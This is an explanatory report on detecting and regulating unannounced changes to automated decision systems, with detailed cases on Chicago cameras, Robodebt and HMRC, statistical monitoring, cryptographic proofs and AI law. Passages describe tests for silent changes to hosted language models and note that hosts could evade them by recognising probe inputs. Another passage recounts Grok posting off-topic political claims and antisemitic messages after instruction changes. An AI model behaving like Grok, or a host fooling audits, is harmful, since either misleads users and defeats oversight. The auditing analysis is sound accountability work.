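The delay was shortest where people could tell from their own case that something was wrong. A British parent knew that she had not emigrated and could phone HMRC as soon as her payment stopped, but a Dutch parent had no way to know that her citizenship had raised her risk score. The table includes only changes that somebody found, so hidden changes in general probably last longer than these.

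### Watching the counts

An operator, or an auditor with access to its data, can often find a change much sooner by tracking how many people the system acts against. Redflex's contracts with Chicago required the company to check the camera data for anomalies every day. But the Chicago Office of Inspector General found that the contracts never defined an anomaly, and the city had no record of asking for the results. In 2014 the city and Xerox introduced daily alerts that compare each camera's violations with its average over the previous 60 days. The alerts also cover traffic and the violation rate, which helps staff recognise a jump caused by a detour or a street festival.

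Such an alert works well for a sudden jump. The low trigger speed in 2011 added about 30 tickets a day at one camera, when the average Chicago camera issued four or five. An alert would probably have gone off within days.

It works badly for a slow rise, because the average rises too. Suppose an operator lowers a threshold a little at a time, so that the count grows by 1 percent a day. After 60 days the count is 82 percent higher than at the start. Divided by the average of the previous 60 days, it is:

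60 × 0.01 / (1 − 1.01⁻⁶⁰) ≈ 1.33

The number of people the system acts against stays only 33 percent above its trailing average for as long as the growth continues. An alarm set at 50 percent therefore never sounds, even after six months, when the system is acting against six times as many people.

A lasting fault also becomes part of a trailing average. At the Chicago intersection with the broken detector, the average number of violations in the right-turn lane would have fallen to almost zero after 60 days. The alarm would then have sounded on the few days when the detector worked.

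One remedy is to compare counts with a fixed baseline from a period when someone had checked the settings. Measured this way, the growing count passes 150 percent of its starting level on day 41. Xerox's reports to the city similarly compare the month so far with the same period a year earlier, which also accounts for seasonal changes. But a fixed baseline goes out of date, and an operator that can reset it at will can hide a rise.

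A cumulative-sum test, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, can detect much smaller changes. It adds up each day's excess over the baseline, after subtracting an allowance for ordinary variation, and never lets the total fall below zero:

new total = max(0, old total + today's count − baseline − allowance)

Suppose a system normally flags 100 people a day, give or take about 10. The auditor sets an allowance of 5 and an alarm for when the total passes 50. A hidden change then raises the daily average to about 110.

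| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count | 112 | 103 | 115 | 108 | 118 | 101 | 113 | 109 | 116 | 107 |
| Total | 7 | 5 | 15 | 18 | 31 | 27 | 35 | 39 | 50 | 52 |

No single day looks alarming, but the total passes 50 on day 10. The next table compares the three methods, leaving out random variation.

| What happens to the count | 50% above trailing average | 50% above fixed baseline | Cumulative sum |
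|---|---|---|---|
| Rises 1% a day | Never sounds | Day 41 | Day 15 |
| Jumps 10% and stays there | Never sounds | Never sounds | Day 11 |
| Doubles and stays there | Day 1, but stops after 20 days | Day 1 | Day 1 |

The greater sensitivity leads to more false alarms. With these settings, a camera whose behaviour never changes would set off the alarm about once every two and a half years, so an operator with 300 such cameras would get a false alarm roughly every three days. The operator could raise the alarm level, but would then detect real changes later.

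### Replaying old cases

A rise in the count can have different causes. If an agency flags 260 people this month instead of 200, it may have lowered its threshold from 60 to 55, or drift may have pushed more scores above 60. Dividing the count by the traffic or the caseload corrects for drift in volume. It would not have explained the jump at Chicago's damaged traffic signal, where the same number of drivers behaved differently.

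A replay test can distinguish drift in the outside world from a change to the system. The auditor stores a fixed set of cases with the decisions the system made on them at approval, and regularly runs the cases through the live version. Drift cannot alter the results because the cases are fixed, so any changed result must come from retuning, retraining or a fault.

The pattern of changed results can help identify what the operator changed. If the newly flagged cases all score between 55 and 60, and their scores have not changed, the operator has lowered the threshold from 60 to 55. If the scores have changed, the operator may have retrained the model or changed the points it assigns.

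The set should include many cases near the threshold. If 2 percent of all cases score between 55 and 60, a random set of 50 has a 36 percent chance of containing none of them and would then miss the change. A single stored video with a recorded yellow light of 2.9 seconds would have exposed Chicago's 2.9-second rule on its first day.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) used the same approach on AI models that companies host for other people. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, they sent the letter "x" every hour to 189 hosted models for more than four months and recorded the probabilities each model gave to the possible next words. These probabilities fluctuate a little even when nobody changes the model, so the researchers looked for large shifts between one day's average and the next. They found 37 suspected changes. When they asked four of the hosting companies about earlier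 suspected changes, two would not share details and two did not reply.

The test costs about 14 cents a year per model at typical prices, but only 23 percent of the hosted models the researchers could reach on a large marketplace provide these probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only the model's answers. It searches for short inputs on which a model's two most likely next words are almost exactly tied. With randomness set to its minimum, the model sometimes gives one word and sometimes the other, and even a tiny change to the model tends to break the tie. The researchers checked 53 hosted models daily for 23 days, and 8 changed. In one case, the host had redirected requests to an entirely different model, as confirmed in its public change log.

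Neither method can distinguish a new model from new hardware, and many of the changes they detect may not matter to an agency. A sensible agency would use these methods as a low-effort first check, then replay its own stored cases to see whether any decisions had changed.

Replay also misses changes made outside the part of the process it tests. naviHealth's software would have produced the same forecasts after managers narrowed the target from 3 percent to 1 percent. HMRC accidentally switched from 12 months of travel data to five years, which changed the input to the process, so replaying records stored from the pilot would have given the same results as before. Replaying stored videos would not have revealed Chicago's low trigger speed, because a car has to trigger the camera before there is a case to review.

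An auditor can fill some of these gaps by mixing stored cases into reviewers' ordinary work and by recording what data each search requests. The auditor should keep the stored cases secret, because an operator that recognised them could handle them as it did before the change. Chauvin and colleagues warn that companies hosting AI models could evade their test in the same way.

### Why few appeals do not mean few mistakes

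Appeals are a poor measure of accuracy, though operators may be tempted to use them because they already have the figures. From 2007 through 2013, Chicago car owners contested 4.6 percent of their red-light tickets, and hearing officers dismissed 9.6 percent of those. These figures are consistent with an error rate of 0.4 percent across all tickets, if everyone with a wrongful ticket appealed and won, or of 9.6 percent, nearly 400,000 tickets, if the uncontested tickets were wrong as often as the contested ones.

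The low figure is probably closer to the truth, because the accounting firm that reviewed the spike tickets found less than 1 percent of them invalid.

Many people with a good case do not appeal. An owner who would lose $60 in pay by attending a hearing over a $100 ticket can expect to come out ahead only if her chance of winning is above 60 percent. Others cannot tell what they would have to challenge, as happened with Robodebt.

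The trend in appeals can mislead too, as the Chicago Office of Inspector General's yearly figures show.

| Year | Tickets contested | Contested tickets dismissed | Dismissals per 1,000 tickets issued |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 5.5% | 8.0% | 4.4 |
| 2009 | 5.1% | 9.3% | 4.8 |
| 2011 | 4.2% | 11.0% | 4.6 |
| 2013 | 4.0% | 11.0% | 4.4 |

Dismissals per 1,000 tickets were the same in 2013 as in 2007, so the overturn rate alone could have misled someone into thinking that the cameras were getting worse. Perhaps the rate rose because owners with weak cases had stopped appealing.

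Appeals would not have exposed the low trigger speed. At the 2011 rates, the 1,618 extra tickets would have led to about 68 appeals and 7 dismissals, in a year with 2,827 dismissals across the city. Hearing officers had little reason to dismiss these tickets, because they were deciding whether the driver had run the light, not whether the camera should have reacted. The 2.9-second rule was easier for them to spot because the length of the yellow light was part of the evidence.

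Rechecking a random sample of decisions gives much better evidence of accuracy than appeals do. If an independent reviewer examines 500 decisions and finds 25 wrong, the true error rate is probably between 3 and 7 percent, however many people appealed.

### Proving which settings are in use

An auditor who has approved a system may not know whether the operator still uses that version. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) points out that publishing a system's code does not solve this problem, because people still cannot tell whether the published rule decided their own case. The paper proposes that operators use cryptography to commit to a rule in advance.

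The simplest tool is a hash, a short string of characters that a standard formula computes from a file. Changing a threshold from 60 to 59 in a settings file produces a completely different hash, and nobody can feasibly construct another file with the same hash as the original. If an operator publishes the hash of its settings file in a newspaper on 1 March, a court can later demand the file, recompute the hash and confirm that the operator had this exact file on that date.

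A hash alone can reveal a simple setting. If the file contains only a whole-number threshold from 0 to 100, anyone can hash all 101 possibilities and see which one matches. To prevent this, the operator hashes the file together with a long random number, producing what cryptographers call a commitment, and keeps the number secret until it has to reveal the file.

Publishing a commitment to the settings every day would cost the operator almost nothing. If the operator reused the same random number until the settings changed, a new commitment would mark the date of a change. If the count jumped on the same day, an auditor would know which file to ask for.

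An operator can also protect its change record by including the previous entry's hash in each new entry. If someone alters or removes an old entry, the later hashes no longer match, and an outsider who holds a copy of the latest hash can detect the tampering. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* (2017) proposes a version that uses a blockchain, a public shared ledger, to prevent backdating while keeping the records secret. In Chicago, such a log could have proved that maintenance entries were missing after Xerox erased the computers, but it could not have restored the entries, because a hash does not contain the data it was computed from.

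A commitment shows what was in the file, but not that the system used it. To show that the system did use it, Kroll and colleagues suggest a zero-knowledge proof, which lets someone prove a statement without revealing the information behind it. The operator publishes separate commitments to its rule, a claimant's data and the decision, and then a proof that applying the rule to the data gives that decision. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the rule or the data. If the proofs for 1,000 claimants all refer to the same rule commitment, the operator applied the same rule to all of them.

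In one common method for checking a calculation, the operator expresses it as equations between polynomials, and the checker tests them at a random point. Two different polynomials of degree 100 can agree at no more than 100 points, so if the checker chooses from trillions of points, an operator that did the calculation wrong will almost certainly fail the test.

*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) applies the technique to a lender that has to prove its credit scores come from the approved model. The auditor receives the proof but never sees the model, and still has to check separately where the approved input data came from.

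### What proofs cost and what they leave out

Proofs for language models are still very slow to produce. *zkComposer* (Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues, 2026) tested an existing method on GPT-2, a 2019 model that is tiny by current standards. The model produced its response in less than a tenth of a second, but the proof took 148 seconds on a machine with 192 processor cores. Splitting the proof into parts that run at the same time made it up to 6.84 times faster, but it would still take more than 200 times as long as the response.

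Proofs take longer to generate for larger models. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports proving times of 104 seconds for the smallest version of GPT-2 and 526 seconds for a larger one, with an input of only 16 tokens (words or parts of words). In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) found that none of four AI vendors offered such proofs, and put the technique in a category that needs roughly 5 to 10 more years of research.

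The technique is more practical for small systems. *Jolt Atlas* (2026) describes a method that took 14 seconds on a laptop to prove the output of a model with about 250,000 parameters (adjustable numbers). Checking the proof took half a second. An agency that made 25,000 decisions a month with a model this small could prove all of them in about four days on one laptop. A scorecard with a few dozen indicators, like the Dutch one, is much simpler than this model.

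Often, though, the auditor does not need a proof. An auditor who is allowed to see the model should rerun the decision and compare the results. In *Agree on the Model, Verify the Inference* (2026), generating a proof for one section of a language model took 41 seconds and checking the proof took 0.2 seconds, while rerunning the section took 0.09 seconds. Proofs are worth the extra time mainly when the operator has a good reason to hide its settings from the auditor, as it might with a fraud threshold.

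A valid proof also does not make a rule lawful or accurate. Australia's Department of Human Services could have proved that it had averaged each Robodebt recipient's income correctly, and the debts would still have been unlawful. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that applying a rule consistently does not make it a good rule. Kim (2017) replies to them in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination* that technical tools alone cannot prevent discrimination, because its causes often lie outside the code.

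*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) showed that a model could pass a cryptographically proved test with over 99 percent accuracy and then be right less than 30 percent of the time on new cases. Auditors should therefore use test cases that the operator has never seen.

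## Rules for changing a system already in use

Most laws on automated decisions focus on what an operator must do before launch. British officials could drop the payroll check from the child benefit scheme without telling the board that approved it, because no rule required them to. Newer laws cover later changes, but mainly changes to software. They usually don't cover changes to staff targets or manual checks, which can alter just as many decisions.

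### What the EU counts as a substantial modification

The European Union's AI Act sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include many used in public benefits, policing, migration and hiring. The provider, normally the vendor, must first show in a conformity assessment that the system meets requirements such as accuracy, human oversight and record-keeping. The Act calls an operator a "deployer". An agency that builds its own system is both provider and deployer.

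The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a "substantial modification" as a later change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance with the requirements or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

According to the European Commission's *Article 25*, a deployer who makes such a change to a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties, and the system needs a new conformity assessment. The original provider has to help, which since July 2026 has explicitly included disclosing the system's known limitations and failure modes. Even so, few agencies would want to become legally responsible for software they did not write, so they have a strong reason to keep their changes below the threshold that triggers these duties.

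### Does a foreseen threshold change escape?

Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, describes a retailer that uses a vendor's software to rank job applicants. The retailer lowers the cut-off for its shortlist on the vendor's settings screen, without changing any code or training data. Schnurr thinks this may shift the risks, but leaves the question of whether it is a substantial modification to future guidance.

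On a literal reading, a change the provider foresaw is not a substantial modification, whatever its effects, because it does not meet the first condition. Suppose a vendor's assessment of a benefit-scoring system covered thresholds from 50 to 90, and an agency lowers its threshold from 80 to 60. Among the 1,000 invented claimants used earlier, the number wrongly flagged rises from 18 to 90, but the agency needs no new assessment. Lowering the threshold to 40, which is outside the foreseen range, would be a substantial modification if, for example, the system's accuracy then no longer met the Act's requirements.

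There is a good argument for reading "foreseen" more narrowly, to mean that the vendor tested the system at 60 and judged the results acceptable, not just that it built a slider that goes down to 60. The Act takes roughly this approach to systems that keep learning after launch, exempting only changes that the provider determined in advance and documented. The definition also borrows from older EU product law, under which Schnurr says a change is substantial if it takes a product outside its original risk assessment. If the vendor never considered 90 wrongful flags, that assessment hardly covers them.

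The narrower reading makes more sense, but nobody can rely on it yet. *Article 96*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the European Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modification, and these were still in preparation in June 2026. Until the guidelines or a court settle the question, a vendor can make its product more attractive by having a wide range of thresholds assessed, because customers can then move the threshold freely within that range. A wide range is harmless if the vendor tests both ends of it.

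### Logs, human oversight and older systems

Deployers also have duties that apply whether or not they modify anything. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires them to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. They must suspend use and alert the authorities if they have reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. If a vendor's instructions required a payroll check before any payment stopped, an agency that dropped the check would break its duty to follow those instructions.

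But the same article leaves deployers free to organise their own staff. A target like naviHealth's 1 percent margin would probably be lawful unless it left reviewers with no real authority to disagree with the software.

High-risk systems must also record events automatically, including those that help identify a substantial modification, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*. Deployers must keep these logs for at least six months, which is often too short. Of the previous section's nine hidden changes with a known delay, at least five took longer than that to come to light. An event log also differs from a change record. It may show that the system flagged a claimant with a score of 62, but not who lowered the threshold to 60 or why.

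Some of the most harmful systems would fall outside the Act. The Act defines an AI system as one that "infers" how to produce its output, and its preamble excludes systems that only follow rules written by people. Robodebt's averaging and ICE's hand-assigned points would probably not qualify, but the Dutch risk model probably would, because staff retrained it on past applications.

None of the high-risk rules apply yet. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains that the EU postponed them with an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as benefits and policing, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026. The EU delayed the rules partly because the technical standards were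 not ready, and only one had appeared by October.

According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, the Act applies to high-risk systems already in use on those dates only if their design changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A private company could therefore keep an older system outside these rules indefinitely by making only small changes, or by persuading a regulator that its changes are small.

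### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides more precisely which changes to medical software need a new review. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its product. The FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025) lists three parts of the plan: the changes the manufacturer intends to make, the method for developing and testing each one, and an assessment of the benefits and risks.

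If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes described in it without further approval, as long as each one passes the plan's tests. If a change is not in the plan, or fails a test, the ordinary rules apply and usually require a new application.

A similar plan would remove much of the doubt about thresholds in the EU. The benefit agency's plan might allow any threshold between 50 and 90, as long as no more than 30 percent of the people flagged were false positives. In the invented example, false positives make up 23 percent of the people flagged at a threshold of 80 and 51 percent at 60, so the agency could not move to 60 even though that is within the allowed range.

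Few manufacturers use the option. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found plans for only 28 of the 168 AI devices authorised in 2024. At least one manufacturer is known to have carried out its plan. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, an updated version of Fibresolve, which helps diagnose a lung disease, had to meet the accuracy targets set for the original and do no worse for subgroups of patients. This does not show how often other manufacturers follow their plans.

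The plans are also written for manufacturers. If a hospital tells its staff to act only on the most urgent alerts, patients may be worse off even though the manufacturer has not changed the device.

### Canada, the United States and Australia

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making has applied to federal departments since 2019, and it covers hand-written rules as well as trained models. A department must complete and publish an impact assessment before launch, then update it on a schedule and whenever the system's functionality or scope changes. Removing "release" from a detention tool clearly changes its functionality, but it is less clear whether lowering a threshold does. Departments that use proprietary software must also keep every released version of it, which would make a replay test much easier.

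Compliance has been hard to judge from outside the government. In 2024 Joanna Redden, a Canadian researcher, counted about 300 uses of AI and automation across the federal government, which had then published 18 impact assessments. Many of those tools made no decisions about people and did not need an assessment, so the number of missing assessments is smaller than the difference between the two counts.

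In the United States, the White House budget office's memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025, covers federal agencies' "high-impact" AI. Agencies must test a system before use, assess its impact and monitor it once deployed, including for later changes. Someone who did not work on the system must review the assessment. Agencies had a year to comply, and their chief AI officers can waive requirements. Like the EU's law, the memorandum excludes systems that only follow human-written rules, so ICE could argue that its risk score is exempt. The memorandum also does not bind private insurers or state agencies such as Michigan's.

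Australia's Robodebt Royal Commission recommended that agencies publish the business rules and algorithms behind automated decisions so that independent experts could examine them. It also recommended a body with the power to audit such systems. The government accepted these proposals, at least in principle, and began consulting on a legal framework in late 2024. If Robodebt's rules had been published, experts would have seen that the scheme relied on averaging, which the department had concealed from cabinet.

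The Royal Commission also wanted every new budget proposal to state whether it needed a change in the law. Robodebt's cabinet proposal contained such a statement, but it was wrong, so a rule like this depends on someone checking the statement. The commission recommended that agencies attach their legal advice, which would have made the 2014 warning harder to leave out.

### Public registers of algorithms

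The Dutch and British governments publish registers that describe the algorithms their agencies use. A register could reveal an unannounced change if agencies listed their settings and kept old versions of each entry. But entries usually give only a general description, such as "The system selects high-risk applications for review", which remains true if the agency changes the threshold.

Both registers have also been incomplete. In October 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit found that only 5 percent of the 433 AI systems it counted in central government were in the Dutch register, which was voluntary. Britain made its register mandatory for central departments in 2024, but a parliamentary committee found only 33 entries in January 2025. Both registers have since grown, though a longer register may still contain out-of-date entries.

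The table below shows whether each rule would have required someone to assess or disclose each of four kinds of change, assuming the rule covered the system and the operator obeyed it.

| Rule | Changed threshold | Dropped check | Removed output | New staff target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Probably not, if the provider foresaw it | Yes, if the provider's instructions required the check | Probably | Probably not |
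| FDA change plans | Yes, if the manufacturer made it and it could affect safety | Only if the check was part of the device | Yes, if the manufacturer made it | No |
| Canada's directive | Unclear | Probably | Yes | No |
| US memorandum | Yes, through monitoring | Yes, if the check was part of human oversight | Yes, through monitoring | No |
| Australian proposals | Yes, if published rules are kept up to date | Yes, if it was a published rule | Yes | No |
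| Dutch and British registers | Only if the entry lists it | Only if the entry lists it | Probably | No |

The last column is the weakest. Staff targets are part of personnel management, which laws about software rarely cover, and an employer can introduce one by email.

### Rules that remove the financial incentive

Another approach is to make a harmful change less profitable. Illinois forbids cities to pay camera vendors based on the number of tickets or the revenue, so Chicago paid a flat fee. But the ban does not remove the city's own incentive, and the city itself adopted the 2.9-second rule.

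Vendors and cities have also found ways around such bans. California forbids payment per ticket too, but some cities there signed "cost-neutral" contracts, under which the city never had to pay the vendor more than the fines brought in. Suppose the fee is $6,000 a month and the city receives $100 per ticket. Each of the first 60 tickets earns the vendor another $100, as if it were paid per ticket, and the fee is flat after that. A California court held that Fullerton's contract, which had such a clause, broke the ban.

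There is little direct evidence on whether these bans reduce wrongful tickets. A useful study would compare independently checked error rates before and after a city changed how it paid its vendor.

Sending fines to a separate fund has a clearer effect on the operator. In 2006 a North Carolina court ruled that High Point had to give 90 percent of its red-light camera fines to public schools, as the state constitution required. The remaining 10 percent would not cover the vendor's fee, and several cities in the state shut down their cameras. This removed the incentive to issue doubtful tickets but also ended enforcement that may have prevented crashes.

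Greenville later kept its cameras by passing the fines to the school board, which then reimbursed the city for the cost of the programme. The state's supreme court allowed this in 2024. It seems a reasonable compromise, because the city recovers its costs without making a profit. But a city could count too much as a cost, such as the salaries of police officers it would have employed anyway.

A separate fund also works badly if the government can cut its other contributions to it. Baicker and Jacobson found that American counties did something similar when they reduced police budgets after large drug seizures. If a county gives its schools $1 million less because fines brought in $1 million, the county has in effect kept the fines.

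Legal minimum yellow times, by contrast, limit the setting itself. From January 2009 Georgia required an extra second of yellow at intersections with cameras. Violations fell sharply, and several towns near Atlanta soon ended their programmes because fines no longer covered the cost. The drop suggests that many earlier tickets went to drivers who missed the light by less than a second. The early figures do not show whether Chicago is right to object that drivers eventually learn to use the extra time.

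A minimum yellow time protects drivers only if officials cannot easily lower it. In 2011 Florida's transportation department changed its standard to let engineers base yellow times on the posted speed limit, even where most drivers went faster, and some yellows became shorter. The department lengthened the minimum times after a television station reported the change in 2013. A legal minimum also would not have prevented Chicago's 2.9-second rule, because that rule did not change the timing of the lights.

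### When the instructions to a language model change

Operators can change a system built on a language model by editing a sentence in its instructions. Such a system usually has standing instructions written in ordinary language, a model supplied by another company, and tools such as a search of payroll records.

Suppose an agency tells a model to summarise each claimant's file and "mention any conflict between records", then later changes the instruction to "treat any conflict between records as a likely overpayment". Every caseworker then reads summaries that are more likely to suggest an overpayment, although nobody has changed the code. If the agency removes the payroll search, the model can no longer check whether a claimant is still working in Britain, and the effect could resemble that of HMRC's dropped check.

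In May 2025 Grok, a chatbot that answers posts on the social network X, began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to posts on unrelated subjects. Its developer, xAI, said that someone had changed the bot's instructions without authorisation at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI said the person had bypassed its review process for such changes.

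xAI's account establishes that someone changed Grok's instructions, and anyone on X could see the effect. But the company did not name the person or explain the motive. It promised to publish the instructions, prevent employees from changing them without review and set up a team to monitor the bot around the clock.

These measures did not prevent another failure two months later, when Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. This time xAI blamed an update to other software that fed old instructions to the bot, and said the update had been active for 16 hours. A review process that covers only the main instructions can miss text that reaches the model by another route.

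Comparable cases in public decision systems are hard to find, but that is only weak evidence that they are rare. Users noticed Grok's replies within hours because they were public and bizarre. A claimant who gets a slightly harsher decision cannot tell that the agency had just edited a sentence in the system's instructions.

The EU's rules may cover some of these changes. Schnurr says guidance should address changes such as new tools, altered safeguards and revised instructions that unlock new capabilities, and also considers a vendor's switch to a newer model unclear. A company that turns a general-purpose chatbot into a tool for ranking job applicants becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The law is less clear if its staff only ask an office chatbot to compare a few applicants.

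Replay tests also need more cases, because a language model can give different answers to the same question. Suppose it recommends refusal in 10 percent of cases under the old instructions and 15 percent under the new ones. A test of 50 cases would produce about 5 recommended refusals before the change and 7 or 8 after, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The agency would need about 700 cases for each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the change with a standard statistical test.

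### A workable change procedure

A better rule would cover any change to software, staff instructions or targets that could alter whom the operator acts against. The operator would complete a short record before making the change. For the benefit agency that wants to lower its threshold, the record might look like this:

| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Change | Threshold lowered from 80 to 60 on 1 March |
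| Reason | Two new investigators can handle more cases |
| Expected effect per 1,000 claimants | 25 more overpayments found, 72 more people wrongly flagged |
| Approved by | The head of appeals, who has no savings target |
| Replay test | Only stored cases scoring from 60 to 79 should change |
| Notice | Public log gives the date, reason and expected effect |
| Expiry | 1 September, unless the approver renews it |

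The estimate of the effect on people is the most important entry. An official who sees only "threshold 80 to 60" may sign without much thought. If the estimate shows that the agency will wrongly flag nearly three people for each extra overpayment it finds, the official has to decide whether that is acceptable.

The approver should not have a revenue or savings target, and her pay and promotion should not depend on anyone who does. This makes her only partly independent, because she still works for the agency. Someone outside the agency, such as the board that authorised the system, should approve changes with large effects.

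The replay test checks whether the operator made the change it described and no other. Testing a new staff target instead requires comparing reviewers who have the target with reviewers who don't.

An expiry date forces the agency to compare its forecast with what happened. The forecast for a threshold of 60 is that about 51 percent of flagged claimants will be false positives. If the agency carefully rechecks a random sample of 200 flagged claimants, it should find about 103 false positives. More than about 117 would be strong evidence that the forecast was too optimistic, and the agency should then restore the old threshold unless someone can justify the new one.

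Someone could also lie in the record, as an official did when he described Robodebt to another department. A signed and dated statement at least makes it easier to find out later who misled whom. The procedure also would not have stopped ICE from removing its release recommendation if the approver had agreed with the policy, but it would have put the reason and the expected number of extra detentions in writing at the time.

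### Is the procedure worth the cost?

For most threshold changes, preparing a record costs little compared with what is at stake. If the record for Chicago's 2.9-second rule had taken ten working days to prepare at $800 a day, it would have cost $8,000, or about ten cents for each of the 77,000 tickets.

The objection is stronger for operators that make many small changes. An agency that edits its language model's instructions every week cannot send every minor edit to an independent approver. It could run the replay test first and make a one-line entry if decisions do not change beyond ordinary variation. It could also get a whole class of changes approved in advance, as medical software manufacturers do. Because many small edits may add up to a large change, the agency should also keep comparing the current version with the original.

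The delay caused by requiring approval is a more serious problem. When HMRC discovered that it was suspending payments to eligible families, each week of waiting for approval to fix the error would have hurt more of them. An operator should be able to make an urgent change immediately, record it the next day and seek approval afterwards. If the change is not approved within two weeks, it should lapse.

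Reserving this route for changes that reduce enforcement does not always protect people. A higher threshold at Meta spares honest advertisers but leaves more users exposed to fraud. British police could have called their return to the lower face-matching threshold urgent because forces were losing leads. Under a two-week limit, they would have had to show how many of those leads had pointed to the right person.

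The final objection is that notice helps people evade enforcement. This is a risk with speed cameras, because a driver who knows that tickets start at 10 miles per hour over the limit can drive 9 over without getting one. But Chicago announced that it was lowering its threshold to 6 miles per hour over the limit, and still issued 1.5 million tickets in five months. Publishing a camera's threshold may improve safety if the threshold is low enough, since drivers slow down to stay below it.

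Knowing a risk score's threshold does little to help someone cheat. Someone who learns that an agency now investigates scores above 60 still does not know her own score or how to lower it. The indicators and their points are more sensitive, so the agency can reasonably show them only to an auditor or a court. It can still tell the public when it lowered the threshold and how many more innocent people it expects to flag. The Chicago inspector general went further and advised publishing the camera settings, which makes sense for a system that measures speed and time.
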